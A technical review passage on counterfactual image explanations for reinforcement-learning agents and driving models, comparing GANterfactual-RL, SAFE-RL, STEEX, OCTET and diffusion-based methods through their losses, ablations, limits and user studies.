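$$L_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)] \qquad L_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The discriminator learns to predict which action the agent chose by minimising the left loss on recorded frames. The generator minimises the right loss, which falls from about 2.3 to about 0.1 as the discriminator's probability for the target action rises from 10% to 90%.

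These losses alone would let the generator ignore the query frame and draw any typical frame for the target action. There is also no correct answer to compare the edit with, because no recording shows the same moment with the agent acting differently. StarGAN solves this with a round trip. The generator translates the frame to the target action, then translates the result back to the original action, and the loss compares the outcome with the frame it started from:

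$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\big[\|s - G(G(s,a'),a)\|_1\big]$$

The discriminator and the generator each minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_D = -L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls}^{a} \qquad L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls}^{a'} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec}$$

Huber and colleagues keep StarGAN's original settings, with *λ_cls* = 1 and *λ_rec* = *λ_gp* = 10, although Choi and colleagues had tuned them on photographs of faces. They train for 200,000 batches of 16 frames and update the discriminator five times for every update of the generator. Their one change is to leave out the mirrored images that StarGAN also trains on, because a mirrored game frame, unlike a mirrored face, may be impossible in the game or call for a different action.

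After training, an edit takes a single pass through the generator, about 0.01 seconds, with no search in a latent space.

### Preparing the recorded play

The generator learns about the agent only through the action labels on the recorded frames. Huber and colleagues collect 400,000 states per agent and, as in CSE, one action in five is random. But they label each state with the action taken, not the policy's probabilities, so they drop the states in which that action was random.

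Next they remove duplicate frames, so that situations the agent keeps returning to do not dominate the training. Finally they balance the actions by discarding frames of the more common ones until every action has as many frames as the rarest. In the code that Huber and colleagues released, a first, milder balancing step comes before the search for duplicates to save memory, and a last step sets aside a tenth of the frames for testing.

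The three Pac-Man agents differ only in their rewards and how they were trained. The blue-ghost agent learned from the game's normal score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points. The power-pill agent was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent received one point for every step it survived. After cleaning, 230,450 states remained for the blue-ghost agent, 277,045 for the power-pill agent and only 40,580 for the fear-ghosts agent. Since the sets are balanced over five actions, the fear-ghosts generator had about 8,100 frames per action, compared with 46,000 for the blue-ghost generator. The fear-ghosts set is probably smaller because an agent that only has to stay alive can repeat the same safe movements for a long time, and this agent survived about nine times as long per game as the other two.

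To measure the effect of the preparation, Huber and colleagues trained a second generator for the blue-ghost agent without it. Validity, the share of edits for which the agent chooses the target action, fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Sparsity, the share of pixel values an edit leaves unchanged, fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The average size of the changes stayed about the same.

This is one comparison for one agent, and it removes all the steps together, so it doesn't show whether the duplicates or the imbalance did more harm. The test frames also came from the cleaned and balanced set, which gives every action equal weight. A generator trained mostly on the agent's most frequent actions would have trouble on such a test, so part of the drop may only reflect that mismatch. For Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues skipped the balancing and the general removal of duplicates, to stay comparable with Olson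 and colleagues, and still reached a validity of 0.70 for the normal agent. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but careful preparation is evidently not necessary for success in every game.

### An imitation of the agent

The generator never receives the agent's response to an edit. It trains against *D_cls*, which only imitates the agent, and the training settings in the released code leave the field for an agent file empty. After training, the agents chose the target action for 46% to 70% of the edits, depending on the agent. That is well above chance with five or six actions to choose from, but unless edits are checked on the agent, a viewer has a good chance of seeing one that does not work.

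*D_cls* imitates the agent imperfectly partly because the two receive different inputs. *D_cls* receives one colour frame, 176 by 176 pixels for Pac-Man, while the agent receives four smaller grey frames. The agent may turn round when a ghost at a given spot is approaching and carry on when it is leaving. If the newest frame looks the same in both cases, *D_cls* can only learn how often each action occurs for that frame. *D_cls* also receives colour, which the agent does not, so an edit that alters a hue but hardly its brightness can change the output of *D_cls* and then almost vanish when the frame is turned grey for the agent.

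The other reason is that the formula trains *D_cls* only on recorded frames. If the generator learns to produce a half-drawn ghost because it raises the predicted probability of "right" to 95%, training *D_cls* does not correct that prediction. *D_src* may reject the half-drawn ghost as unrealistic, but it has no information about what the agent would do.

Huber and colleagues report how often the agent accepts the edits but not how often *D_cls* does, so we can't tell how many failures come from each of three possible causes: the generator may fail to satisfy *D_cls*, *D_cls* may disagree with the agent, or the agent may react to receiving the same frame four times. Running both networks on every edit would separate the first cause from the other two and take very little extra work.

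### What the round trip allows

The reconstruction loss is the only part of the objective meant to keep the edit small, but it compares the original frame with the frame after the return trip, not with the edited frame that the viewer sees. Suppose the generator turned "left" into "right" by mirroring the whole picture. The mazes in Ms. Pac-Man are symmetrical, so the mirrored frame would look realistic, and it would often suit the action "right". Mirroring it again on the return trip would restore the original exactly, so the reconstruction loss would be zero even though nearly every object had moved. The loss does not rule this out, although a network that mostly processes small neighbourhoods of pixels is unlikely to learn it.

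The loss also penalizes some small edits that would make good explanations. In the frame where a ghost blocks the way to the pill, for example, a generator that erases the ghost has to restore it to the right place when it translates the frame back, even though the edited frame no longer shows it. Erasing the ghost therefore gives a higher loss than leaving it where it is.

The generator can avoid this penalty by hiding information about the original frame in the translated one. Generators trained to translate images and back are known to do this. A network that translates aerial photographs into street maps and back, for example, can store details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to notice, then use the pattern to reconstruct them. In a Pac-Man frame, slightly brighter pixels in an empty corridor could record where the ghost was.

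The results of Huber and colleagues leave this possibility open. For the fear-ghosts agent, the edits changed 55% of all pixel values, but the average change over the whole frame was only 0.5% of the brightness range. The values that changed therefore moved by an average of about two steps on a scale of 255. Some of these changes must be large, since a ghost that appears or disappears is plainly visible, so most of the others must be even smaller. The faint changes may be a hidden record of the original frame, or they may simply reflect the imprecision of a network that redraws every pixel. Resetting them all to their original values before translating the frame back would distinguish the two explanations, because a generator that depends on a hidden pattern would then fail to restore the frame.

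The same operation would more usefully show a viewer whether the visible edit changed the agent's action. If the agent still chooses the target action without the faint changes, the visible edit is responsible. If it returns to its original action, the edit that the viewer was asked to interpret had little to do with the result.

### Putting the policy into the loss

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) still translate each frame to another action and back, but they use the policy itself instead of an imitation of it. They also give the generator a saliency map, which shows the parts of the frame that most influence the policy. They tested the method on three Atari games and two driving simulations, a highway and a roundabout. The driving images are simple top-down drawings in which the agent's car is a green box and the other cars are blue boxes.

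Eigen-CAM produces the map *m* by extracting the dominant pattern from a network's internal activations and turning it into a heat map over the frame. The method takes no target action as input, so the map marks what stands out to the policy in that state, not what would favour a particular alternative action. Errors in the map carry over into the edits.

The generator has the structure of *AttentionGAN*, an image-translation network by Tang and colleagues. It draws a new image *C*, called the content, and a mask *Att* with values between 0 and 1, and combines them with the original:

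$$s' = Att \odot C + (1 - Att) \odot s$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The output keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and uses the new content where the mask is 1. GANterfactual-RL cannot copy pixels this way, so it has to redraw the whole background. The generator produces the mask itself, so the mask is separate from the saliency map.

To make the edit change the action, Samadi and colleagues minimise

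$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')]$$

This is StarGAN's generator loss with the real policy *π* in place of *D_cls*. The policy's weights stay fixed, and gradients pass back through it to the generator. The discriminator then needs to output only a realism score. Dropping its second output, along with other changes, cut the number of parameters by 43% compared with *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023), the group's earlier method for classifiers of driving photographs. *SAFE* used an imitation of the explained network during training, as in StarGAN.

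Two more losses connect the saliency map to the edit:

$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[\|(s - s') \odot (1 - m)\|_1\big] \qquad L_{pred} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[\|m' - M(s')\|_1\big]$$

The fuse loss penalizes every change to the frame, and penalizes it more where the policy's saliency map has low values. Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the loss if its saliency is 0.9 and 0.45 if its saliency is 0.1. Unlike the round trip, this limits the edit directly. It also discourages adding something new where the policy was not attending, such as a car in an empty lane, though that may be the change that would make a driving agent brake.

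Along with the edited state, the generator predicts the saliency map *m′* that the policy would have for it, and the prediction loss compares this prediction with the map that Eigen-CAM actually produces, *M(s′)*. Samadi and colleagues added this loss because the generator in the 2023 method merely copied its input map, both into the prediction and into the mask. Having to match the real map may also leave the generator less room to hide information about the original in its prediction, which it receives together with the edited frames on the return trip.

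The formula that Samadi and colleagues print for the generator's total loss is

$$L_G = -L_G^{adv} + \lambda_{cls}L_{cls} + \lambda_{fuse}L_{fuse} + \lambda_{pred}L_{pred}$$

The paper's total loss omits the reconstruction loss. This looks like a slip, since the paper describes that loss in detail and lists a weight of 10 for it among the training settings. The 2023 paper's total omits it too. The total also has a sign error, because it subtracts an adversarial loss that is already defined as minus the discriminator's score for the edit. A generator trained on the formula as written would learn to draw frames that look fake. The instructions published with the *SAFE-RL* code do not state the loss, so anyone reproducing the method should read the training code before relying on the equation.

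Samadi and colleagues switched the two new losses on and off for one agent on the simulated highway:

| Fuse loss | Prediction loss | Edits that changed the action to the target | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 77% | 78% |
| off | on | 95% | 77% |
| on | off | 81% | 55% |
| on | on | 100% | 58% |

The fuse loss reduces how much of the frame changes, and the prediction loss makes the edits work more often. Surprisingly, the generator in the first row reaches only 77%, although it already has the mask, the saliency map as input and the real policy in its loss. GANterfactual-RL, which has none of these, reached 74% in the same test, so putting the policy into the loss seems to have helped little by itself. One possible reason is that the reconstruction loss, with ten times the weight, limited the edits. The mask alone also doesn't keep the background still, since 78% of the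 pixels changed. These results come from one agent in one environment, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

A generator trained directly against the policy can use the policy's gradients to learn faint adversarial patterns that flip the policy's output. Training against the imitation largely avoids this risk, because a pattern that fools *D_cls* may not transfer to the agent. The fuse loss offers little protection inside the salient regions, where it barely penalizes changes. A validity of 100% is therefore weaker evidence of a meaningful edit than it would be if the generator had never had access to the policy.

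The edits Samadi and colleagues show are visible and mostly sensible. In the highway example, the agent originally chose "faster". It switches to "left" when the edit fills the lane ahead and the right lane with cars, to "right" when it fills the lane ahead and the left lane, and to "slower" when it surrounds the agent's car. For "idle", which means keeping speed, the edit blocks only the right lane. This edit explains little because the car was already at top speed and the agent rated "idle" and "faster" equally.

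### Frames that move

SAFE-RL's generator outputs the four grey frames that the agent receives, plus a colour version of the newest one for the viewer. GANterfactual-RL generates only the newest frame and gives the agent four copies of it.

Repeating one frame four times may do limited harm in Pac-Man, because characters do stop at walls. In Pong, the ball moves throughout a rally, so four identical frames show a ball hanging in the air. The agent never met such a state in training, and its response may be close to arbitrary. Two rallies can also share the same newest frame while the ball travels towards the agent in one and away from it in the other. The correct action may be "up" in the first and "stay" in the second, and no edit to a single frame can show that difference.

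Samadi and colleagues argue that the repeated frame "risks misleading labels" and especially harms the discriminator's training. The labels are correct, since Huber and colleagues record the agent's response to the real stack of four frames. But *D_cls* receives only one of those frames, so it has to learn to predict the label from incomplete input.

Drawing all four frames removes this problem, but the frames then have to fit together. A car that advances in the first two frames and jumps back in the third is impossible, even if each frame looks fine. SAFE-RL has no loss specifically for motion. Only the round trip and the discriminator, which receives the frames together and can learn to reject such jumps, encourage consistent movement. The saliency map does not help, because the fuse loss applies the same map to all four frames, although a fast ball is in a different place in each. Redrawing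 the ball's earlier positions can therefore incur a high loss, even when the direction of its flight determined the action.

The viewer also needs the whole sequence, because an edit that reverses the ball's direction may change only the three older frames and leave the colour picture unchanged. For Pong, Samadi and colleagues show the newest frame with arrows marking the ball's path.

### What the policy has to reveal

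The methods so far differ in how much access they need to the policy, and that can determine which one to use before quality is considered.

| Method | Needed to train it | Needed for each explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CSE | The policy's internal vector and action probabilities | The internal vector and gradients through the last layers |
| GANterfactual-RL | The action chosen in each recorded state | Nothing beyond the frame |
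| SAFE-RL | Internal activations and gradients through the whole policy | Internal activations, to compute the saliency map |

A laboratory that has trained its own agent can use any of these methods. Someone examining a purchased driving system that outputs only a manoeuvre can use GANterfactual-RL, because it needs only states and the actions taken in them. Huber and colleagues applied it without changes to agents from three different training algorithms. The examiner still needs either enough control over the system to add random actions or recordings varied enough to make this unnecessary. The choice of method is similarly restricted when a network's output passes through hand-written safety rules. SAFE-RL could explain the network, but its gradients would usually stop at the rules, and its edits would leave out the rules' effect. GANterfactual-RL treats the network and the rules as one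 system.

If only the policy's actions are available, one can still run the policy on every edit and discard those that don't produce the target action. This takes little compute, but GANterfactual-RL has no random input, so it always produces the same edit for a given frame and target. If that edit fails, there is no other to show. One solution would be to train a generator on the policy's actual outputs, without using its gradients. Seldon's *CFRL*, a method in the Alibi library, trains a counterfactual generator by reinforcement learning, so the explained model only has to return an output for each edit. Seldon offers it for predictive models in general, and an image policy that takes a stack of frames would be a much harder case.

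The group behind SAFE-RL had earlier found another way around gradients. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) trains a small second network, the student, to imitate the image policy. Instead of an image, the student receives a list of object properties, such as the position and speed of each car. The method of Wachter and colleagues is then used to search for the smallest change to the list that makes the student choose the target action. Searching over pixels produced noise, but this search can change only 24 numbers in the driving tasks and 16 in Pong, each with a specific meaning. The simulator draws the altered list as an image, and the edit counts as valid only if the original policy also takes the student's action.

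This loosens the requirement. The student can learn from the policy's scores for all actions or from the chosen action alone. With only the chosen action, it earned 83% to 100% of the original agent's reward in the driving tasks and 52% to 92% in Pong. A student can earn the same reward while making different decisions, so the final check on the original policy matters.

This method requires someone to supply the object list and a program that can draw it. Simulators usually have both, but for video from a real car someone would have to build them. Samadi and colleagues claim that the edits are guaranteed to be plausible, and every car in them does look like a car. But the search formula contains only the student's output and the distance from the original list, so it does not prevent two cars from overlapping or a car from leaving the road.

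The method of Huber and colleagues needs only labelled states, so it was easy to move from images to lists of numbers, as Gajcin and colleagues did in their 2026 bike-sharing study. The reverse model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* needs an agent that already has a world model to extend, which is a much stronger requirement.

All of these generators are harder to apply to policies with continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. GANterfactual-RL needs a finite set of actions to define its domains, and the driving agents in SAFE-RL choose among five manoeuvres. One could divide the steering range into sections and treat each as an action, but the agent may then cross a boundary by turning the wheel half a degree further, and an edit that explains such a small change is of little use. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*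 avoids this problem by altering sequences of actions, but it doesn't produce edited frames.

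## Editing street scenes through the latent codes of a pretrained generator

Road photographs are harder for a generator to learn from than Atari frames. The Atari generators train on the agent's own play, and nearly all the recorded frames show the same maze walls, ghosts and pills. BDD100k, a public collection of 100,000 driving scenes, is a fixed set, so researchers can't record more examples of a rare situation, and each street has its own buildings, vehicles and light. At the usual working size of 512 by 256 pixels, a photograph also has more than four times as many pixels as a Pac-Man frame in GANterfactual-RL, yet the driving decision may depend on only a few of them, such as those that show whether a traffic light is red.

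In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) retrained two existing explanation methods on these photographs. DiVE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, produced almost uniformly grey images. Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a GAN to push an image towards the other decision, produced blurred images that lost important details. STEEX instead uses a generator pretrained on street scenes independently of the model being explained, so the same generator can be used to explain many models.

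On these photographs, STEEX explains a classifier that predicts from a single image whether the car can move forward or has to stop or slow down. The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, an extension of BDD100k with 20,000 scenes and labels for the actions that each situation allows. It receives no earlier frames, speed or destination, and its output does not move a car. Jacob and colleagues did not test it in closed-loop driving, where each output changes where the car goes and therefore what the camera records next, and their term "decision model" fits it better than "policy". An edit can show what makes the classifier predict "stop", but not whether a car under its control would brake in time.

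### One code for each class of region

STEEX first runs a segmentation network that assigns every pixel of the photograph to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree, producing a map of the scene's layout, *S*. An encoder then summarises how each class looks in the photograph as a vector called a style code. The generator *G*, a GAN with the SEAN architecture, redraws the scene from the layout and the style codes. The encoder and generator were trained together on 10,000 images.

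To explain a decision, STEEX keeps the layout and changes the codes. It starts from the photograph's own codes *z^I* and minimises

$$-\log M_y\big(G(S, z)\big) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{N} \|z_c - z_c^{I}\|_2^2$$

Here *M_y* is the probability that the decision model gives to the target decision *y*, and the sum runs over the classes. As in the search of Wachter and colleagues, one term favors the target decision and the other keeps the edit small. All the networks stay fixed during the search, which takes 100 steps of gradient descent.

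STEEX gives the decision model the finished image at every step, which CSE does not. This probably explains much of why STEEX's validity is above 99.5%, far higher than CSE's, although STEEX also has the easier task of flipping a two-way decision. However, STEEX needs the decision model's gradients for every explanation.

Jacob and colleagues set *λ* to 0.3, the highest value at which nearly all edits still worked on the training images. A single weight for all images has to be low enough for those that are hardest to change, so the search probably changes easier images more than it needs to. It also runs for all 100 steps even if the decision changes early. In the published face portraits with scores, most edits raise the classifier's confidence in the target to about 90% or more, well beyond the point where the decision changes. Adjusting *λ* for each image, as Wachter and colleagues do,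 would give smaller edits but take more computing.

Some evidence suggests that the edits reflect the model being explained. Jacob and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise young faces, giving one only the top of each portrait, another the middle and the third the bottom. STEEX mainly changed hair colour for the first, wrinkles for the second, and facial hair and the neck for the third. The generator was the same each time, so the differences must come from the classifiers. Jacob and colleagues did not repeat this test on street scenes, where it is harder to control what a model bases its decisions on.

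### A green light and a stopped car

A user can restrict the edit by choosing which codes may change, such as those for traffic lights. The search then leaves the others as they are. An example from Jacob and colleagues shows why this is useful.

The query photograph shows a red traffic light and a stopped car ahead, and the decision model outputs "stop". STEEX first searches without restrictions for an edit that changes this decision. In the edited picture, the light is green, the brake lights of the car ahead are off, and the model outputs "move forward". To test whether both changes are needed, Jacob and colleagues repeat the search and allow only the traffic light's code to change. The light turns green, the stopped car still blocks the way, and the model again outputs "move forward". For this photograph, a green light is enough to make the model choose to move forward despite an obstacle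 in the car's path, which would be dangerous in a real vehicle.

This result comes from only one photograph. Showing that the model generally ignores stopped cars at green lights would require repeating the restricted edit on many such scenes and counting how often the decision flips. It would also help to run the opposite test on the same photograph, holding the light red and letting only the car's code change.

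Restricted edits can also mislead. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the buildings to change, STEEX added green or red gleams to the facades, which flipped the decision to "move forward" or "stop". The researchers suggest investigating the model further before deployment. The gleams do expose a weakness, since a reflection or a neon sign might have the same effect. But the search had to flip the decision by changing only the buildings, so the result doesn't show that the buildings influenced the model's decision on the original photograph.

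The fixed layout keeps the edited scene recognisable, but it also rules out many of the changes that matter most to a driver. The generator draws a car wherever the layout marks one, so STEEX can repaint that car or switch off its brake lights, but it cannot move the car ten metres further away, remove it, or put a pedestrian on an empty crossing. If a model stops because the car ahead is too close, STEEX has to change something else to make it go, such as the brake lights, and a viewer may mistake that for the reason the model stopped.

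All cars in a photograph share one code. In one example, the brake lights of the car in front change more than those of a car in the next lane, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to rely mostly on the vehicle ahead. But the search cannot adjust the two cars separately, so the difference may instead come from how the generator draws the shared code at two places in the picture.

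### Objects that can move

Some of the same researchers removed both limits a year later in *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the generator with BlobGAN. BlobGAN composes a scene from ellipses, or blobs. Each blob has five spatial numbers (two for position and one each for size, aspect ratio and rotation) and a separate vector for appearance. The generator places the blobs on a canvas and turns the canvas into an image. The researchers trained it with 40 blobs on BDD100k, which took 17 days on one graphics processor.

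BlobGAN learns without object labels, only through adversarial training against a discriminator. Most of its blobs come to represent a particular kind of object in a particular part of the scene. A blob disappears from the image when its size falls to zero or below, so a gradient search can remove or add an object by changing that one number.

OCTET's search has the same form as that of STEEX, with a different distance:

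$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\phi_k - \phi_k^{q}\|_1 + \|\psi_k - \psi_k^{q}\|_1$$

The vector *φ_k* holds the spatial values of blob *k*, *ψ_k* holds its appearance values, and *q* marks the values for the query photograph. STEEX sums squared changes, which favours spreading an edit thinly over many values, as it does with pixels. Summing absolute changes instead discourages edits to objects that contribute little to the decision. This is meant to produce edits in which one car moves and the others stay where they are.

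The user can let the search change only positions, only appearances, or only certain blobs. Restricting it to certain blobs requires knowing which blobs represent which cars. Zemni and colleagues removed each blob in turn from 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many car pixels vanished. They then plotted where each blob's centre lay in 10,000 generated scenes. Blob 30, for instance, represents a car in the middle of the image, and blob 35 a car on the right. They confirmed this by resizing and moving the blobs by hand.

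In OCTET's version of the task, the model makes separate yes-or-no predictions for moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In one example, a car ahead seems to have its brake lights on, but the model does not predict "stop". When the search may change only that car, it brings the car closer and makes its brake lights stand out more, and the model then predicts "stop". When the search may instead change car blobs that are invisible in the photograph, it adds another vehicle with its brake lights on, and the model also predicts "stop". Zemni and colleagues call the second finding unexpected and say it could warrant further investigation. Of these changes, STEEX could have produced only the brighter brake lights.

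The method also works for models whose output is an image, such as a network that marks the drivable lanes in a photograph. Zemni and colleagues changed this network's output by hand, for example by deleting a lane, and used OCTET to search for a street scene that would produce the altered output. The resulting scenes showed that the network marks a lane behind broken white lines as drivable but not one behind a double yellow line.

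### The starting image is already a copy

A pretrained generator can only edit images that it can generate, so both methods first have to find latent codes that reproduce the photograph, a step called inversion. The search then starts from this copy, which is never exact.

STEEX obtains its codes in a single pass through the encoder. OCTET also starts with an encoder, but then adjusts the blobs of each photograph by gradient descent to reduce four differences:

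$$L_{LPIPS}(G(\phi,\psi), x^q) + L_2(G(\phi,\psi), x^q) + L_2\big(f_M(x^q), f_M(G(\phi,\psi))\big) + L_2\big((\phi,\psi), E(x^q)\big)$$

The first two terms compare the copy with the photograph *x^q*. One uses LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each image, and the other compares the images pixel by pixel. The third term compares the decision model's internal activations, *f_M*, for the two images. The fourth keeps the blobs near the encoder's initial estimate, *E(x^q)*. Without it, some objects disappeared from the copy, especially grey cars that blend into the road.

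The third term has the largest effect on whether the copy still leads to the same decision as the photograph:

| Stage of OCTET's inversion | LPIPS to the photograph | Copies with the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, trained on generated images | 0.572 | 63.1% |
| Encoder, after further training on real images | 0.546 | 71.5% |
| Gradient descent without the third term | 0.415 | 73.0% |
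| Gradient descent with all four terms | 0.423 | 91.3% |

Even in the best case, about one copy in eleven changes the decision before the search for an edit begins. If the new decision is the target, the image could count as a success even though the method has explained nothing. To avoid this, researchers can run the decision model on each copy, drop the photographs whose copies change the decision, and show viewers the edit next to the copy rather than next to the photograph.

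The last two rows of the table show that adding the third term raises the share of preserved decisions by 18 points, but the copies look no more like the photographs than before. The term may restore small details that barely affect LPIPS, such as a brake light. It may also add a faint pattern that only this decision model responds to, because the optimisation uses the model's own activations. Testing the copies on a second decision model trained separately on the same task would help to tell these explanations apart, since a restored brake light should influence both models.

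Inversion also accounts for most of the visible difference between the photograph and the final picture. Jacob and colleagues measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The copies of the BDD100k photographs scored 56.3, and the finished edits 58.8. Zemni and colleagues report that OCTET's search adds hardly any distance from the photograph. They also ran the search on generated pictures, which need no inversion, and found the edits satisfyingly sparse. Explaining one photograph takes about 28 seconds, 85% of which is spent on inversion.

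### How good the edits are

On BDD100k, STEEX had an FID of 58.8, a large improvement over the 141.6 of Progressive Exaggeration. STEEX still redraws the whole scene, while some later methods do not. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists an FID of 1.02 on the same kind of stop-or-go decision for ACE, a diffusion method that changes only part of the photograph. Part of this gap exists because FID favors methods that leave pixels untouched. But an untouched background also makes the edit easier for a viewer to find.

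Zemni and colleagues compared OCTET and STEEX on four decisions, with several weights on the distance penalty. With a weak penalty, every method reached a validity of about 99% or more on each decision. With the strongest penalty, validity fell to between 44% and 94% across methods and decisions. FID was roughly between 54 and 62, with OCTET scoring better than STEEX. When OCTET could change only appearances, as STEEX does, its edits also stayed closer to the photographs than STEEX's, as measured by LPIPS. When object positions could change, the distance varied more, because LPIPS rises sharply when an object moves, even if nothing else changes.

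None of these numbers measures whether people learn anything from the edits. Zemni and colleagues tested this with 40 volunteers who knew some deep learning. The volunteers studied 16 photographs, each shown with the model's decision on whether the car could turn right, and half of them also saw OCTET's edits. All of them then predicted the model's decisions on 12 new photographs, without edits.

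| Group | Correct predictions | Noticed the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| With OCTET's edits | 70% | 65% |
| Without edits | 52.5% | 0% |

The study used photographs on which the model was correct half the time, so that someone who correctly judged whether the turn was safe would score only about 50%. Zemni and colleagues had also deliberately trained the model so that a car on the left could stop it from turning right. Thirteen of the 20 people with edits mentioned the left side in their written answers. One asked whether the developers had mirrored training images without changing the labels, which would produce this flaw.

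The difference in correct predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028), but the control group had no explanation, so the study does not show that OCTET's edits are more useful than a saliency map or STEEX's edits. The planted flaw also concerned the positions of cars, which OCTET can change but STEEX cannot. Counting everyone who wrote "left" is a crude test, because someone can mention the left side without understanding that the model is wrong to consider it.

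### Newer ways to edit single objects

VOCCE, the method in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026), is the closest successor to OCTET's object codes. It represents an image as a set of "slots", one vector for each object or part, and a diffusion model draws the image from them. The search changes the slots, and a statistical model of what slots normally look like keeps it out of holes in the latent space, where vectors decode badly. OCTET handles this problem only through its distance penalty. But VOCCE's tests used face portraits and synthetic arrangements of textured objects, so it is still unclear how well slots would work for a crowded street.

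Most work on driving models edits photographs without inverting them. Researchers cut out one object and let a general image model fill in the background, or describe the change to an image editor in words, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). In *What Do They See?* (2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues removed single objects from 210 photographs, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They fed each pair to Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a path for the car, and measured how far the path shifted on average. Removing a red traffic light shifted it by 0.76 metres, and removing a green one by 0.23 metres. In one scene, removing a tennis racket shifted the path more than removing any other object.

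This improves on STEEX and OCTET in two ways. Most of the photograph should stay as it was, which avoids inversion error, and the explained model outputs a path instead of a yes or no. But the method only removes objects and doesn't search for edits that lead to a target decision. It can show that the car ahead matters, but not how much closer the car would have to be for the model to brake. The rankings are also unstable. When Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, so some of the shift in them would occur without any edit, and running the model twice on the same photograph would show how much. The setup is also far from normal driving, since the model received one still image and the other cameras were blank.

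Alpamayo 1 is one of the models that also write out their reasoning, which makes another test possible. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an experiment that removes the object the model gives as its reason and reruns the model. If the written reason changes but the path does not, the reason probably had little influence on the driving.

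Each edit concerns only one scene, whichever method produces it. *GIFT* (Zablocki et al., 2026) collects many counterfactual edits for one classifier, turns them into general statements in words, and tests each statement by editing more images. On BDD driving scenes, this revealed unexpected biases in the classifier. The same procedure could test whether the coloured light on building facades found with STEEX misleads the model often or only in a few photographs.

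The most capable tools for moving objects now come from driving simulation. *HorizonForge* (2026) reconstructs a driving scene in three dimensions, lets a user insert a vehicle or change its path, and renders the result with a video model. *Realistic and Controllable 3D Gaussian-Guided Object Editing for Driving Video Generation* (2025) presents a similar tool for moving, inserting and deleting objects in recorded video. Both are designed to produce test and training scenes, and neither searches for a change that would alter a model's decision, but their scenes would suit such a search. OCTET moves a blob across a flat canvas, where a car that shifts downwards may be closer or merely lower in the picture. In a three-dimensional scene, the same search could measure the distance in metres at which the model stops classifying the road as free.

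## Diffusion models, flow models and prompted image editors

STEEX and OCTET need a GAN trained on street scenes, and they need to pass gradients from the decision model back through it. Newer work loosens these requirements in two ways. Some methods keep the search but replace the GAN with a diffusion or flow model. Others drop the search and use a general image editor to make a change described in words by a person or another model, after which the researchers rerun the policy on the edited image. The three search methods below have results only for image classifiers, but researchers have already used prompted editors to test a driving planner and a robot arm.

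### Guiding a pretrained image model

To search for a counterfactual with a diffusion model, one can add noise to the original image, then use the classifier's gradient to nudge the image towards the target class as the model removes the noise in many small steps. But the classifier was trained on clean images, so its output on partly noisy ones is unreliable. The DiME method avoids this by fully denoising the image at every step and running the classifier on the result. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, estimate that DiME needs around 1,800 steps per edit. Their method builds a classifier based on named concepts into the diffusion network. This avoids the noise problem, but it is hard to see how it would explain a policy that already exists.

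Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, use a cheaper shortcut with Stable Diffusion 3, a large pretrained image model, so nobody has to train a generator. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow model, a close relative of diffusion that mixes image and noise along a straight line. If *z₀* is the latent code of the clean image and *ε* is random noise, the code at noise level *t* is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

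The network *v* learns to predict the difference *ε* − *z₀*. Subtracting *t* times that prediction from *z_t* therefore gives an estimate *ẑ* of the clean code in one calculation. At each step, the method decodes *ẑ* into a picture and moves *z_t* so as to reduce

$$\beta\,\ell\big(\hat f(D(\hat z)), y'\big) + \lambda_1\|z_t - z_0\|_1 + \lambda_2\|z_t - z_0\|_2$$

*D* is the decoder, *ℓ* falls as the target class *y′* becomes more probable, and the other terms keep the code near the original.

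The network *f̂* imitates the explained classifier, so the search needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. Zeid and Bender train the imitation to change its output smoothly, for example by showing it blends of two images, because following an ordinary classifier's gradients tends to produce adversarial noise. To measure the benefit, they test the edits on another smoothed classifier. For an explained classifier that recognises blond hair, 72% of the edits also changed the test classifier's output, compared with 28% when the search followed the explained classifier's own gradients. Among only the edits that changed the explained classifier's output, the figures were 87% and 44%. The 72% and 87% are consistent with about 83% of the edits having changed the explained classifier's output.

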